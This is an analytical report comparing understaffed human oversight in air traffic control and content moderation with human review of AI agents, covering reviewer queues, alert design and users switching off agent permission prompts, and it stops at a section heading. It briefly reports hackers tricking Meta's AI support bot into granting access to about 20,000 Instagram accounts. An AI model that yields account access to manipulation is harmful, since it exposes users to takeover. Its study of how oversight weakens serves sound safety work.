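The committee had hoped that overtime figures would help, since facilities below their staffing targets should need more overtime. But between 2010 and 2024 overtime rose from 2 to 9 per cent of hours worked across all facilities, and even those far above their targets reached 6 or 7 per cent. Staffing and overtime were only weakly correlated, at about −0.4. NATCA could take this as a sign that the targets are too low everywhere, but the committee suspects poor scheduling. In one clear example, the tower in Columbus,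 Ohio, scheduled 27 controllers on Mondays when the FAA's optimal schedule needed 18, and its staff complained of compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on their overtime days. Yet overtime rose most at facilities where traffic had grown and staffing had fallen, as would be expected if the shortage were real.

The union's figure for six-day weeks is also hard to reconcile with the time sheets. The committee found that in the first nine months of the 2024 fiscal year, an average of 6 per cent of two-week time sheets showed 96 hours or more, the equivalent of 12 eight-hour days. A controller who worked six ten-hour days every week would record 120 hours in two weeks. The union may be counting people who work six-day weeks only some of the time. Long hours were also much more common at some facilities than others. At nine of them, more than a fifth of the time sheets reached 96 hours.

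### Close calls, accidents and delays

Between 2010 and 2024 the number of controllers fell by 13 per cent while traffic grew by 4 per cent, so flights per controller rose by about 20 per cent. If safety depended only on workload, close calls should have become more common.

The figures the committee found show no such rise. In 2023, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at a rate of 8.59 times per million operations, compared with an average of 10.33 in 2017–2019. The rate of serious runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway and there is a real danger of collision, was similar to its level before the pandemic. Fatal accidents are too rare to show a trend. An earlier committee found that controllers played a part in 66 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2012, or 0.8 per cent of all fatal crashes, and that most of the 66 involved private rather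 than commercial flights.

The committee refused to conclude from these figures that the shortage was harmless. The count of aircraft coming too close together includes only incidents reported by the centres that handle traffic between airports, not by towers. The FAA has richer data, including confidential reports from staff, but has not opened them to independent research on staffing and safety. An earlier National Academies committee recommended such research in 2014. The FAA seems to think staffing matters. It told the committee that its own analysis had led it to put more people on duty in towers to reduce close calls.

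Delay is one likely reason why the safety figures have barely changed. A flight that leaves an hour late still counts towards the yearly total without adding to peak traffic, so delay can protect safety even when the number of flights grows. The National Academies found that 19 of the largest facilities had fallen 15 per cent below their staffing targets. These facilities handle 27 per cent of commercial operations but account for 40 per cent of all delays, so they have about 1.8 times as many delays per flight as the rest of the system. Large airports are crowded anyway, so the shortage explains only part of that difference.

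Other explanations may also be right. The FAA thinks smoother traffic flow may have made controllers more productive, and overtime has filled some of the staffing gaps. The national figures cannot show how safe an understaffed facility would be if it had to accept every flight on time.

### Running fewer agents

A company that oversees AI agents can also reduce its reviewers' workload by pausing some agents or giving them fewer tasks. In the queueing example, six reviewers received 100 escalations an hour, which waited 106 seconds on average. If two reviewers leave, the company can keep the wait about the same by pausing agents until only about 61 escalations arrive an hour. The team then handles 39 per cent less work with 33 per cent fewer reviewers, because a smaller team needs proportionally more spare capacity.

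If the company does this, the miss rate among the remaining actions should stay much the same, and a manager who looked only at that rate might decide that the two reviewers were unnecessary. A company should therefore report how much work it refused or delayed alongside how many problems it missed. It should also refuse new tasks before it stops those under way, because an agent halted mid-task may leave a database half changed. Controllers hold departures before they delay arrivals for the same reason.

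Managers are most likely to resist a pause when its drawbacks are immediate and the harm it would prevent is uncertain. The NTSB's account of the years before the 2025 collision near Washington gives an example. In 2023, the facility that guided aircraft towards Reagan asked the FAA to cut the airport's arrival rate, including from 36 to 32 an hour for the main northbound runway in good weather. A manager at the tower told investigators that district management called the request "too political" and told them to drop it. Soon after the collision, the FAA cut the rate to 30.

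When arrivals were too close together for departures to take off between them, the tower's controllers asked some arriving pilots to switch to another runway, which meant circling across a helicopter route. The manager described a "make it work" attitude that had become normal. Each time the controllers kept traffic moving this way, the case for accepting fewer flights must have looked weaker.

A company short of reviewers may use similar workarounds, such as approving actions in batches, especially if it has promised customers a delivery time. The people with the authority to pause the agents may also be judged on output, while the reviewers who see the backlog may lack that authority.

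### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided half a mile from Reagan airport. All 67 people on board died. The tower had asked for gaps of four miles between arriving aircraft, but nine of the 16 that landed in the half-hour or so before the collision came closer than that. The local controller had asked the jet's crew to switch runways to make room for departures.

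The same controller was also working the helicopter position. Under the tower's rules, the two positions should normally be separate until 9.30 p.m. on weekdays, but one person had been covering both since 3.40 that afternoon. The NTSB concluded that this "was not the result of insufficient staffing". The tower was below its staffing target, but enough people were on duty to fill both positions. Three certified controllers and one in training were on a break.

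Ten to 15 minutes before the collision, the local controller felt "a little overwhelmed". He considered asking for a separate helicopter controller but did not, because a helicopter then left the area. About 90 seconds before impact, he was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. A separate helicopter controller would have left him with seven. His radio transmissions had risen from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7.

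The controller had already told the helicopter's crew about the jet. They said they could see it and asked to stay clear of it by eye, and he agreed. An automatic conflict alert went off 26 seconds before impact. About six seconds later, he asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. They did not hear that instruction because of a brief transmission from their own helicopter. He did not warn the jet's crew, and he told neither crew to turn, climb or descend.

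A log of only the time from alert to first response would show a prompt six seconds, but no effective action followed, so the conflict still counts as a miss. The NTSB suggests that asking a familiar question took less mental effort than composing a full warning with a position, a distance and an instruction. If so, his workload affected what he said rather than how quickly he responded.

The NTSB concluded that keeping the positions combined increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that the tower should have separated them. It was less certain what separating them would have changed, saying that the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory". Its statement of probable cause listed the placement of the helicopter route first, along with the FAA's failure to review the route and its reliance on pilots to avoid each other by eye.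 It listed the workload of the combined positions as an additional cause.

The people who could have reduced that workload did not recognise the danger in time. The supervisor recalled only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the collision. The assistant, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. A company that expects reviewers to ask for help when overloaded could have the same problem, because a busy person may wait for the rush to pass. The automatic load limit that Reid and colleagues propose would not depend on anyone asking for help.

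### False conflict alerts

A conflict alert is meant to catch what a busy controller misses. At Reagan it makes a sound, flashes beside both aircraft on the radar display and adds them to a list. Controllers there told the NTSB they often heard it, including for aircraft already moving apart. It went off five times in the 18 minutes before the collision.

Most such alerts need no response. The NTSB cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 alerts at 22 facilities, which estimated that 81 to 87 per cent were nuisance alerts. Between one in eight and one in five were therefore useful, a far higher share than the one in 235 bedside alarms that needed action in the Philadelphia children's hospital. In airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of the alerts, and none of these led to an operational error. In 67 per cent of the cases where controllers did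 act on a conflict, they acted before the alert. An unanswered alert is therefore often a sign that the controller had already acted or that the conflict had resolved itself.

People who hear many useless alerts may respond badly to a real one. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists this as a concern at Reagan. The collision is weak evidence for it, because the controller responded within seconds and had been finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert began. A more obvious weakness is that the alert looks and sounds the same however serious the conflict is. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the seriousness of the conflict, which would spare the controller from working that out with 26 seconds left.

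This suggests that teams reviewing AI agents may need to do more than cut false alarms. If an agent is about to delete a database, an alert that names the database and offers a button to stop the deletion would leave a hurried reviewer with less to work out.

### Überlingen and LaGuardia

Late responses also occur when traffic is light. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. According to *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, they were the only two in their sector of upper airspace.

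The controller was covering two workstations because his colleague was taking a break. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the company had relaxed its two-controller rule for quiet periods at night. The software that should have warned him of a conflict was also degraded. He gave his first instruction to avoid a collision less than a minute before impact.

Germany's accident investigation bureau found that one immediate cause was that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, BFU, 2004). Among the systemic causes, the BFU found that managers had failed to ensure that every open workstation was staffed at night. For years they had tolerated a practice in which one controller worked while the other rested.

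The late instruction also conflicted with an automatic one. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system, which instructed the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend and they obeyed, so both aircraft went down towards the same point. Had he said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would probably have climbed. The BFU also blamed the rules for using TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. An organisation that combines reviewers with automated monitors needs a clear rule for which prevails, especially when a reviewer arrives late and does not know what the software has already done.

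Two controllers were also involved in a more recent accident, late on 22 March 2026, when an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York. According to *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (NTSB, 2026), both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital. Claims Journal's *Missed Warnings, Flawed Communication at Play in LaGuardia Crash* (2026) reports that one controller was coordinating the response to an emergency on another plane, so the other was speaking on both of their radio frequencies. The second controller cleared the truck to cross the runway, then told it to stop, but too late.

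The tower's warning system gave no alert. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* explains that the rescue vehicles lacked transponders, which would have let the system track them reliably. The system would not have protected a team relying on it to make up for a missing colleague from this kind of collision.

The NTSB's findings on the LaGuardia accident are preliminary, so it is too early to say how much staffing contributed. Michigan Public's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026) reported that investigators have raised concerns about staffing procedures. In August the FAA moved to fire two controllers, which *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) describes as the start of a wider debate about staffing and safety. Whatever the final report concludes, the accident illustrates a weakness of very small teams. An emergency creates extra work,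 and in a team of two it can leave only one person to do everything else.

### Time on position, fatigue and quiet shifts

The NTSB cites a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues in which expert tower controllers' average detection times for abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The conflict alert near Washington came 26 seconds before impact. A person scanning without an alert could notice some problems within 26 seconds, but others would take far longer.

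Detection also slows during a shift. In a study cited by the NTSB, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found that people in a simulated control room took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, after more than 90 minutes on the task. The union's agreement with the FAA says that controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, which is still longer than 90 minutes. The agreement does not cover supervisors. The supervisor at Reagan had been in that role for almost two and a half hours, and the NTSB thinks he was probably less alert as a result.

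Fatigue from lost sleep is a separate problem. The NTSB found it unlikely that this kind of fatigue affected the controllers at Reagan. The National Academies committee was more worried about the country as a whole, because many facilities have used a rotating schedule in which a controller finishes a morning shift and returns for a midnight shift the same day. Some controllers reported sleeping as little as three hours between the two. The FAA has since lengthened the minimum rest and begun to phase out the schedule. Its analysis of published schedules for 2024 found more than 4,000 breaches of its fatigue rules. The committee could not tell whether short staffing or poor scheduling software caused the breaches, or separate the effects of understaffing from those of the rotating shifts.

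These risks remain when traffic is light. A quiet sector gives a controller little to do between conflicts, as in the long watches that Mackworth studied. Managers also tend to send people on breaks at these times, which may keep the load per controller reasonable but leaves nobody else to notice a mistake. At Überlingen, the second controller would have been useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed.

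Companies that plan to match the number of reviewers to the number of active agents could face the same problem. If ten reviewers oversee 100 agents by day and one oversees ten at night, each reviewer has the same load. But when the night reviewer takes a break or deals with an emergency, nobody is overseeing the agents, whereas one absence during the day still leaves nine reviewers.

### Estimating the risk of combined positions

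Accident reports are useful for understanding how a small team fails because they contain details that hospital records almost entirely lack. Investigators use radar data and recordings to reconstruct events to the second, and interviews to learn what people believed at the time. For instance, they established that the local controller at Reagan thought the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path.

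A manager cannot use the same reports to estimate how much a staffing cut raises the chance of an accident. Investigators start from an accident, so they examine the evening when positions were combined and aircraft collided, but not the many evenings when positions were combined without harm. Staffing the positions separately might halve the risk or barely change it, and a single collision is consistent with either. Knowing the outcome can also make an overload seem more obvious than it was to the people in the tower.

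Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they could provide the missing rates. FAA data for January 2018 to February 2025 include 348 times when a plane and a helicopter came within 500 feet of each other on two of the routes near Reagan National Airport. Researchers could compare how often this happened when the controller positions were combined and when they were separate, adjusting for traffic.

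The tower's logs might have allowed that comparison. But a 2020 inspection found that staff sometimes combined or separated the positions without recording it, and in June 2023 the tower stopped requiring them to record it. The NTSB has recommended that every tower log when and why it combines another position with local control. A company running AI agents could collect better data from the start by recording, with every action, how many reviewers were on duty and how many agents each was responsible for.

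## What content moderation figures show after staff cuts

Social media companies make so many moderation decisions that even a small change in their error rates after a staff cut should show up in the data. But outsiders can see only the figures the companies publish, and the companies usually choose what to measure.

### From upload to appeal

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and acting on them. Software scans new posts and may remove one, leave it up or send it to a human reviewer, called a moderator. Users can report posts that the software left up. Someone whose post is removed can usually appeal, and a reviewer normally rechecks the decision. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes reviewers as a check on the software, because every quarter they clear millions of videos that it flagged. Their decisions also train the software,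 so a staff cut could eventually make the software worse too.

Delay can build up before anyone notices a post, while a report waits for a reviewer, and during an appeal. The post often stays visible in the meantime, and the harm depends on how many people see it. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42 per cent of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 had no views, and another 24 per cent had ten or fewer. A team that reaches popular posts first can prevent much of the harm even if its average response is slow.

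Companies cannot count the harmful posts that everyone missed, so they often publish a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that they found before a user reported them. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 100, including 95 that its software found before any user reported them. The platform's proactive rate is 95 per cent, even though it left up 90 per cent of the hateful posts.

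Facebook also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules, by having reviewers label a sample. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech. Prevalence is the closest thing to a published miss rate, since the sample includes posts that nobody had noticed. But it also rises when users post more hate speech, and measuring it takes reviewers' time.

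### X before and after its takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and soon cut its staff. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required the company to provide figures from before and after the takeover, and published them in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* in January 2024. The response times in the report are for users' reports of hateful conduct.

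| | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Median response, reported posts | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response, reported direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |

The press release from the regulator eSafety, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, describes users waiting "up to 28 hours". That figure is the median for reports about direct messages, so about half of them took longer.

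X dismissed more than half of the moderators it employed directly, but most moderators were contractors, so the total fell by only 13 per cent, from 2,720 to 2,356. The number fell by 8 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region, where about three-quarters of the moderators worked, and by 31 per cent in the rest of the world. If moderators outside the Asia-Pacific region handled languages that their colleagues there did not know, some users lost far more than 13 per cent of their reviewers.

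Reports also increased. According to eSafety, there were about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in Australia in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, a rise of 23 per cent in reports per day. If reports grew at the same rate worldwide, the load per moderator rose by about 42 per cent. The smaller team alone would have raised it by 15 per cent, so the extra reports probably added more than the loss of moderators did.

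Some of those reports may have resulted from the new management's separate decision to reinstate banned accounts. X reinstated 6,103 accounts, a figure that eSafety understands to cover Australia only, and 194 of them had been banned for hateful conduct. X did not monitor the reinstated accounts more closely than others. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that eSafety cites, counted a weekly average of 6,204 antisemitic posts in English before the takeover and 12,762 after it. Weaker moderation may have encouraged some of these posts, in which case the staff cut also increased the work for the remaining staff.

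The effect of losing engineers is harder to isolate. X had no automated detection in direct messages and relied entirely on users' reports, so failing detection software can't explain the slower response there. But the engineers may have maintained the tools that sort reports and send them to moderators. X may also have put public posts first because more people see them, which would have left direct messages with most of the extra delay. The 75 per cent figure could rest on few cases, because X identified only 18 hateful direct messages in the 16 months.

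The median response time to reported posts rose by only 20 per cent, which is surprising given that the load rose by perhaps 42 per cent. Either the team had spare capacity before the takeover, or software handled more of the reports, or moderators spent less time on each. Spending less time on each report would have increased misses without lengthening the wait. X upheld 0.86 per cent of Australian reports before the takeover and 0.75 per cent afterwards, a difference eSafety did not consider significant. Hurried moderators rejecting more valid complaints could explain the small fall, but so could weaker complaints or looser rules. Around the same time, X began to limit the reach of some hateful posts instead of removing them.

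eSafety says that the staff cuts "coincided" with slower responses, which is about as much as the figures support. X also gave several answers that were wrong, irrelevant or badly incomplete, and corrected some of them only after the deadline.

### When the pandemic sent reviewers home

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent reviewers home to protect them from Covid-19 and relied more on software. The resulting shortage of moderators was unrelated to the amount of abuse or a new owner's wishes, so it is a better test than X's cuts. However, the pandemic also changed what people posted, and both companies were improving their software at the time.

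YouTube's software flagged more videos than the remaining reviewers could check. YouTube let the software remove many videos without human review, accepting that some would be harmless, rather than remove only what reviewers had time to confirm and leave more harmful videos up. According to Tubefilter (2020), removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second.

False alarms rose too. Uploaders made 325,000 appeals, up from 166,000, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that 161,000 of them succeeded, raising the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent. Videos reinstated on appeal made up about 1.4 per cent of removals, up from 0.7 per cent in the previous quarter.

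The true share of wrongful removals was surely higher, since uploaders appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals. They also had less reason to appeal than before. YouTube closes a channel that receives three penalties, called strikes, within 90 days, but during the pandemic it mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Some uploaders who would once have appealed a mistaken removal to clear their record probably did not.

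YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy for child safety and violent extremism. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. YouTube gave appeal figures only for all categories combined, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the additional 661,000 removals were correct. The company began bringing reviewers back in September, and Tubefilter quotes YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, as saying that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

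At Facebook, which also owns Instagram, the results varied by category. The table shows how many posts the company acted on in 2020, usually by removing them. The figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and two reports by Facebook's head of integrity, Guy Rosen, including *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020).

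| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic posts, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
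| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Instagram acted on 79 per cent fewer self-harm posts in the second quarter than in the first, and on about half as many posts in the child exploitation category. Rosen attributes both falls to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge such posts and to improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical posts. Losing a reviewer's decision on one image can therefore leave many copies of it up.

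Instagram probably missed hundreds of thousands of self-harm posts in the second quarter, since the number it caught returned to 1.3 million in the third as more reviewers came back. Some of the missed posts may be included in the third quarter's total, which would mean Instagram caught them late. Rosen says the company prioritized the most harmful posts in these categories, so the ones it missed may have been milder than average.

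Removals can evidently fall by millions for reasons other than a shortage of reviewers. Facebook acted on 5 million self-harm posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers did not go home until March, so most of that decline probably happened before the shortage began.

Removals of hate speech more than doubled while self-harm removals fell sharply, a drop that an average over all categories would not have shown. Rosen attributes the increase in hate speech removals to better detection in several languages, including English, Spanish and Burmese. Software therefore more than made up for the missing reviewers in that category, at least in the number of removals.

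It is much less clear how many of those removals were mistakes, because Facebook stopped offering most users an appeal. According to the digital rights group EFF, Instagram received no appeals in the second quarter. In the child exploitation category, Instagram restored 16,200 posts after appeals in the first quarter, but only ten posts in the second. EFF infers that many harmless posts stayed down. This seems right, since the software was working with less human help and is unlikely to have become 1,000 times more accurate.

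Facebook restored 533,000 posts without appeals after wrongly removing them as terrorist content. These made up about 6 per cent of its removals in that category, compared with 3 per cent (199,200 posts) in the previous quarter. The increase may reflect more false alarms, a single large error that the company noticed and reversed, or both.

Facebook also lacked the staff to estimate the prevalence of violent posts and adult nudity that quarter. Removals of violent posts fell by 10 million, which could mean that users posted fewer of them or that Facebook missed more. A prevalence estimate might have shown which. A company overseeing AI agents could have the same problem if the people who handle escalations also check samples of past decisions. When it runs short of staff, it will probably drop the checks first and stop measuring its miss rate just as that rate rises.

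The two companies had opposite rules for posts that no one had time to review. YouTube's rule resembled default-deny and produced false alarms that uploaders noticed and contested. Instagram's treatment of self-harm posts resembled default-allow, and its errors became known mainly because the company published its removals by category.

### Meta's replacement of moderators

The 2020 shortage was temporary, and the software was much weaker than today's. Meta, Facebook's parent company, is deliberately replacing moderators with large language models. It announced in March 2026 that it would introduce these systems "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against account closures and reports to the police.

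By June the schedule looked much faster. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI already handled 50 per cent of review tasks and that Meta wanted it to handle 90 per cent by the end of the year. The 90 per cent refers to tasks, not staff as the headline suggests, and The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the plan covers specific content formats. If the amount of content stays the same, this increase would remove four-fifths of the remaining human work on those formats. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that Meta had also announced 8,000 redundancies in May, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse.

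Meta argues that its new systems are better than the people they replace. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered around 80 languages. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and uses a system only once it consistently outperforms current methods.

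Employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays their descriptions of "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Employees said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. They also said users now find it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

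Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. Those gains are far smaller than the ones it advertised in March, which suggests that the March examples were among the best results.

The reply does not give the miss rate. If reviewers find 60 of every 100 violations, a system that finds 10 per cent more will find 66, cutting misses from 40 to 34. If reviewers find 90, the system will find 99, cutting misses from 10 to 1. Readers cannot tell which example is closer unless Meta publishes the share of violations its reviewers find.

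The company and its employees could both be right, because an average can improve while some users get worse treatment. Suppose that human reviewers make 90 per cent of their mistakes in a few major languages and 10 per cent in all the others. A system that makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes in the major languages and 50 per cent more in the others would make 13 per cent fewer overall. The employees gave no error rates, so their accounts are not a measurement either. Working where the problems arrive and seeing colleagues lose their jobs may also affect their views.

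In March, Meta promised that people would continue to play a key role in appeals against closed accounts. But four months later, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to another AI system. If the second system makes the same kinds of mistakes as the first, appeals will correct few of them, and the low success rate will make the original decisions look accurate.

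Fast responses carry risks when software can act without a person. Meta's AI support assistant usually responds in under five seconds, and Meta has been giving it more power to change users' accounts. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A human support team would have been far slower, but that might have given it time to notice the pattern before the hackers got into so many accounts.

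### TikTok's cuts

*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) lists TikTok moderation cuts of 300 people in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London in 2025. On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 per cent of its staff there, mostly from the department that handles moderation and safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America.

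TikTok points to how much moderation its software already does. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them through automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). This is strong evidence that people could never do the job alone, but weak evidence that the company can manage with fewer moderators. The 97 per cent is a share of the videos removed, so it would stay the same, or even rise, if human reviewers left and nobody found the videos they used to catch.

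The remaining 3 per cent could be up to 5.6 million videos in the quarter, or about 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses, including terrorism, sexual abuse of children and self-harm. If those videos are worse than average, they account for a larger share of the harm than of the removals. TikTok's figures do not include the severity of what each method finds, so they neither support nor refute her claim.

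In an open letter that Israel quotes, the Irish union Data-CWU says the threatened jobs include specialists who write the rules, experts on particular languages and countries, and people who handle the most serious dangers. Losing them might not lengthen any queue in the first month, because the software would keep applying the existing rules. The harm would appear later, when users invent a new code word and nobody on the staff recognises it. Meta says its new systems can adapt to changing slang, but TikTok made its cuts without publishing a test of whether its software can.

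### What company figures can prove

Companies' figures are more credible when they make the company look bad. YouTube had no reason to exaggerate the share of appeals that succeeded in 2020, and Facebook had no reason to invent a collapse in its removals of self-harm content. Favourable figures need more supporting evidence, particularly when the company that benefits from them also decides what counts as an error.

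Meta publishes a figure it calls precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts it at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Wrongful removals on Instagram therefore fell from up to 13 in every 100 to about eight while Meta was handing more of the work to AI, which is evidence in the company's favour. Meta calculates precision from samples of removed posts that people label. It may use two labellers and a third to settle disagreements, according to its *Precision* (2025).

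A platform can raise its precision by removing only the obvious cases. If it removes 1,000 posts and 100 are harmless, its precision is 90 per cent. If it instead removes only the 500 clearest cases, of which 20 are harmless, its precision rises to 96 per cent, but 420 posts that break the rules stay up.

Prevalence should show this, and Meta says it was steady in most categories in the first half of 2026. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.10 to 0.07 per cent of views, which Meta attributes to its language models. Violent and graphic posts rose from about 0.15 to 0.20 per cent on Facebook and from 0.09 to 0.14 per cent on Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations are plausible, but Meta offers no comparison to test them, such as figures from a country where it had not yet introduced the models.

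Meta also keeps changing how it measures prevalence. In late 2025, it attributed several increases in prevalence largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Then, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it announced that AI would help measure prevalence in future reports. If the model that labels the samples misses the same harmful posts as the model that moderates the platform, those posts will not be counted and the published figure will fall. Old figures can also change. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* includes revisions to the 2020 numbers for self-harm.

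Prevalence also depends on the rules. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 to allow more speech, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer do. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group used its own definition of hate, so its finding and Meta's steady prevalence can both be accurate. Its count includes comments that Meta's figure leaves out but users still see.

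Regulators can decide some of the measures that companies report. The figures on X exist because Australian law allowed eSafety to demand them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report twice a year how many moderators they have for each official EU language, the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content, and the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems.

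These reports could support a better test than the company announcements. TikTok's 2025 cuts in Germany and the Netherlands probably affected some languages more than others. Researchers could compare how error rates and delays changed after the cuts for those languages and for languages whose teams stayed the same size. They would have to allow for shared teams and for work that moved to contractors elsewhere. In Facebook's report for January to June 2025, Meta (2025) warns that it could not always separate Facebook's data from those of its other services.

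However, the law gives companies some freedom in how they define an error. If a company counts an automated removal as wrong only when a user appeals and wins, a platform that makes appealing harder will report a lower error rate. By that definition, Instagram's error rate would have fallen almost to zero in the spring of 2020. The median time to act also excludes harmful posts that nobody reports.

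Outsiders can avoid relying on these definitions by testing a platform themselves. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's hate speech rules. Moderators removed only about half. Facebook might dispute some of these judgments, but if the researchers had reported a similar set every month from 2019 onwards, they would have seen both the share of posts missed and the response time change as reviewers went home and came back.

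## Incident reports and usage data from deployed AI agents and driverless cars

Public records of deployed AI agents seldom include the number of people overseeing them. They do show how much review users choose to keep and, for a few incidents, how long it took someone to act.

### Users who switch off their own review

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, a rejection rate 13 times as high. Some of that gap is unrelated to attention, since a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. But attention may also play a part, because plans come only occasionally, while prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

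Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which give instructions directly to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt.

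Some of these rules exempt almost everything. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43 per cent have one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. These may be percentages of all active users or only of users with rules, so the share of all active users with a very broad rule could be between 24 and 48 per cent.

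A company can lose oversight without dismissing anyone. If 40 developers each supervise their own agents and a quarter of their sessions start with approval prompts switched off, command review falls by about as much as if ten developers had left, although the company still lists 40 reviewers. The developers also have fewer prompts to answer, so their response times may improve.

Switching off these prompts may reduce safety only modestly, because people catch so few dangerous commands when prompted. If users caught 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, switching off prompts in a quarter of sessions would lower the overall share caught to about 10 per cent. Some users may also skip prompts only when the agent is working on a disposable copy, where mistakes do little harm. Anthropic does not separate those sessions from ones that could reach live systems.

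The supplier can also reduce human review for many customers at once. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated monitor decides instead of the user, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The approval and bypass rates reflect user behavior before that change.

### What 695 incident reports record

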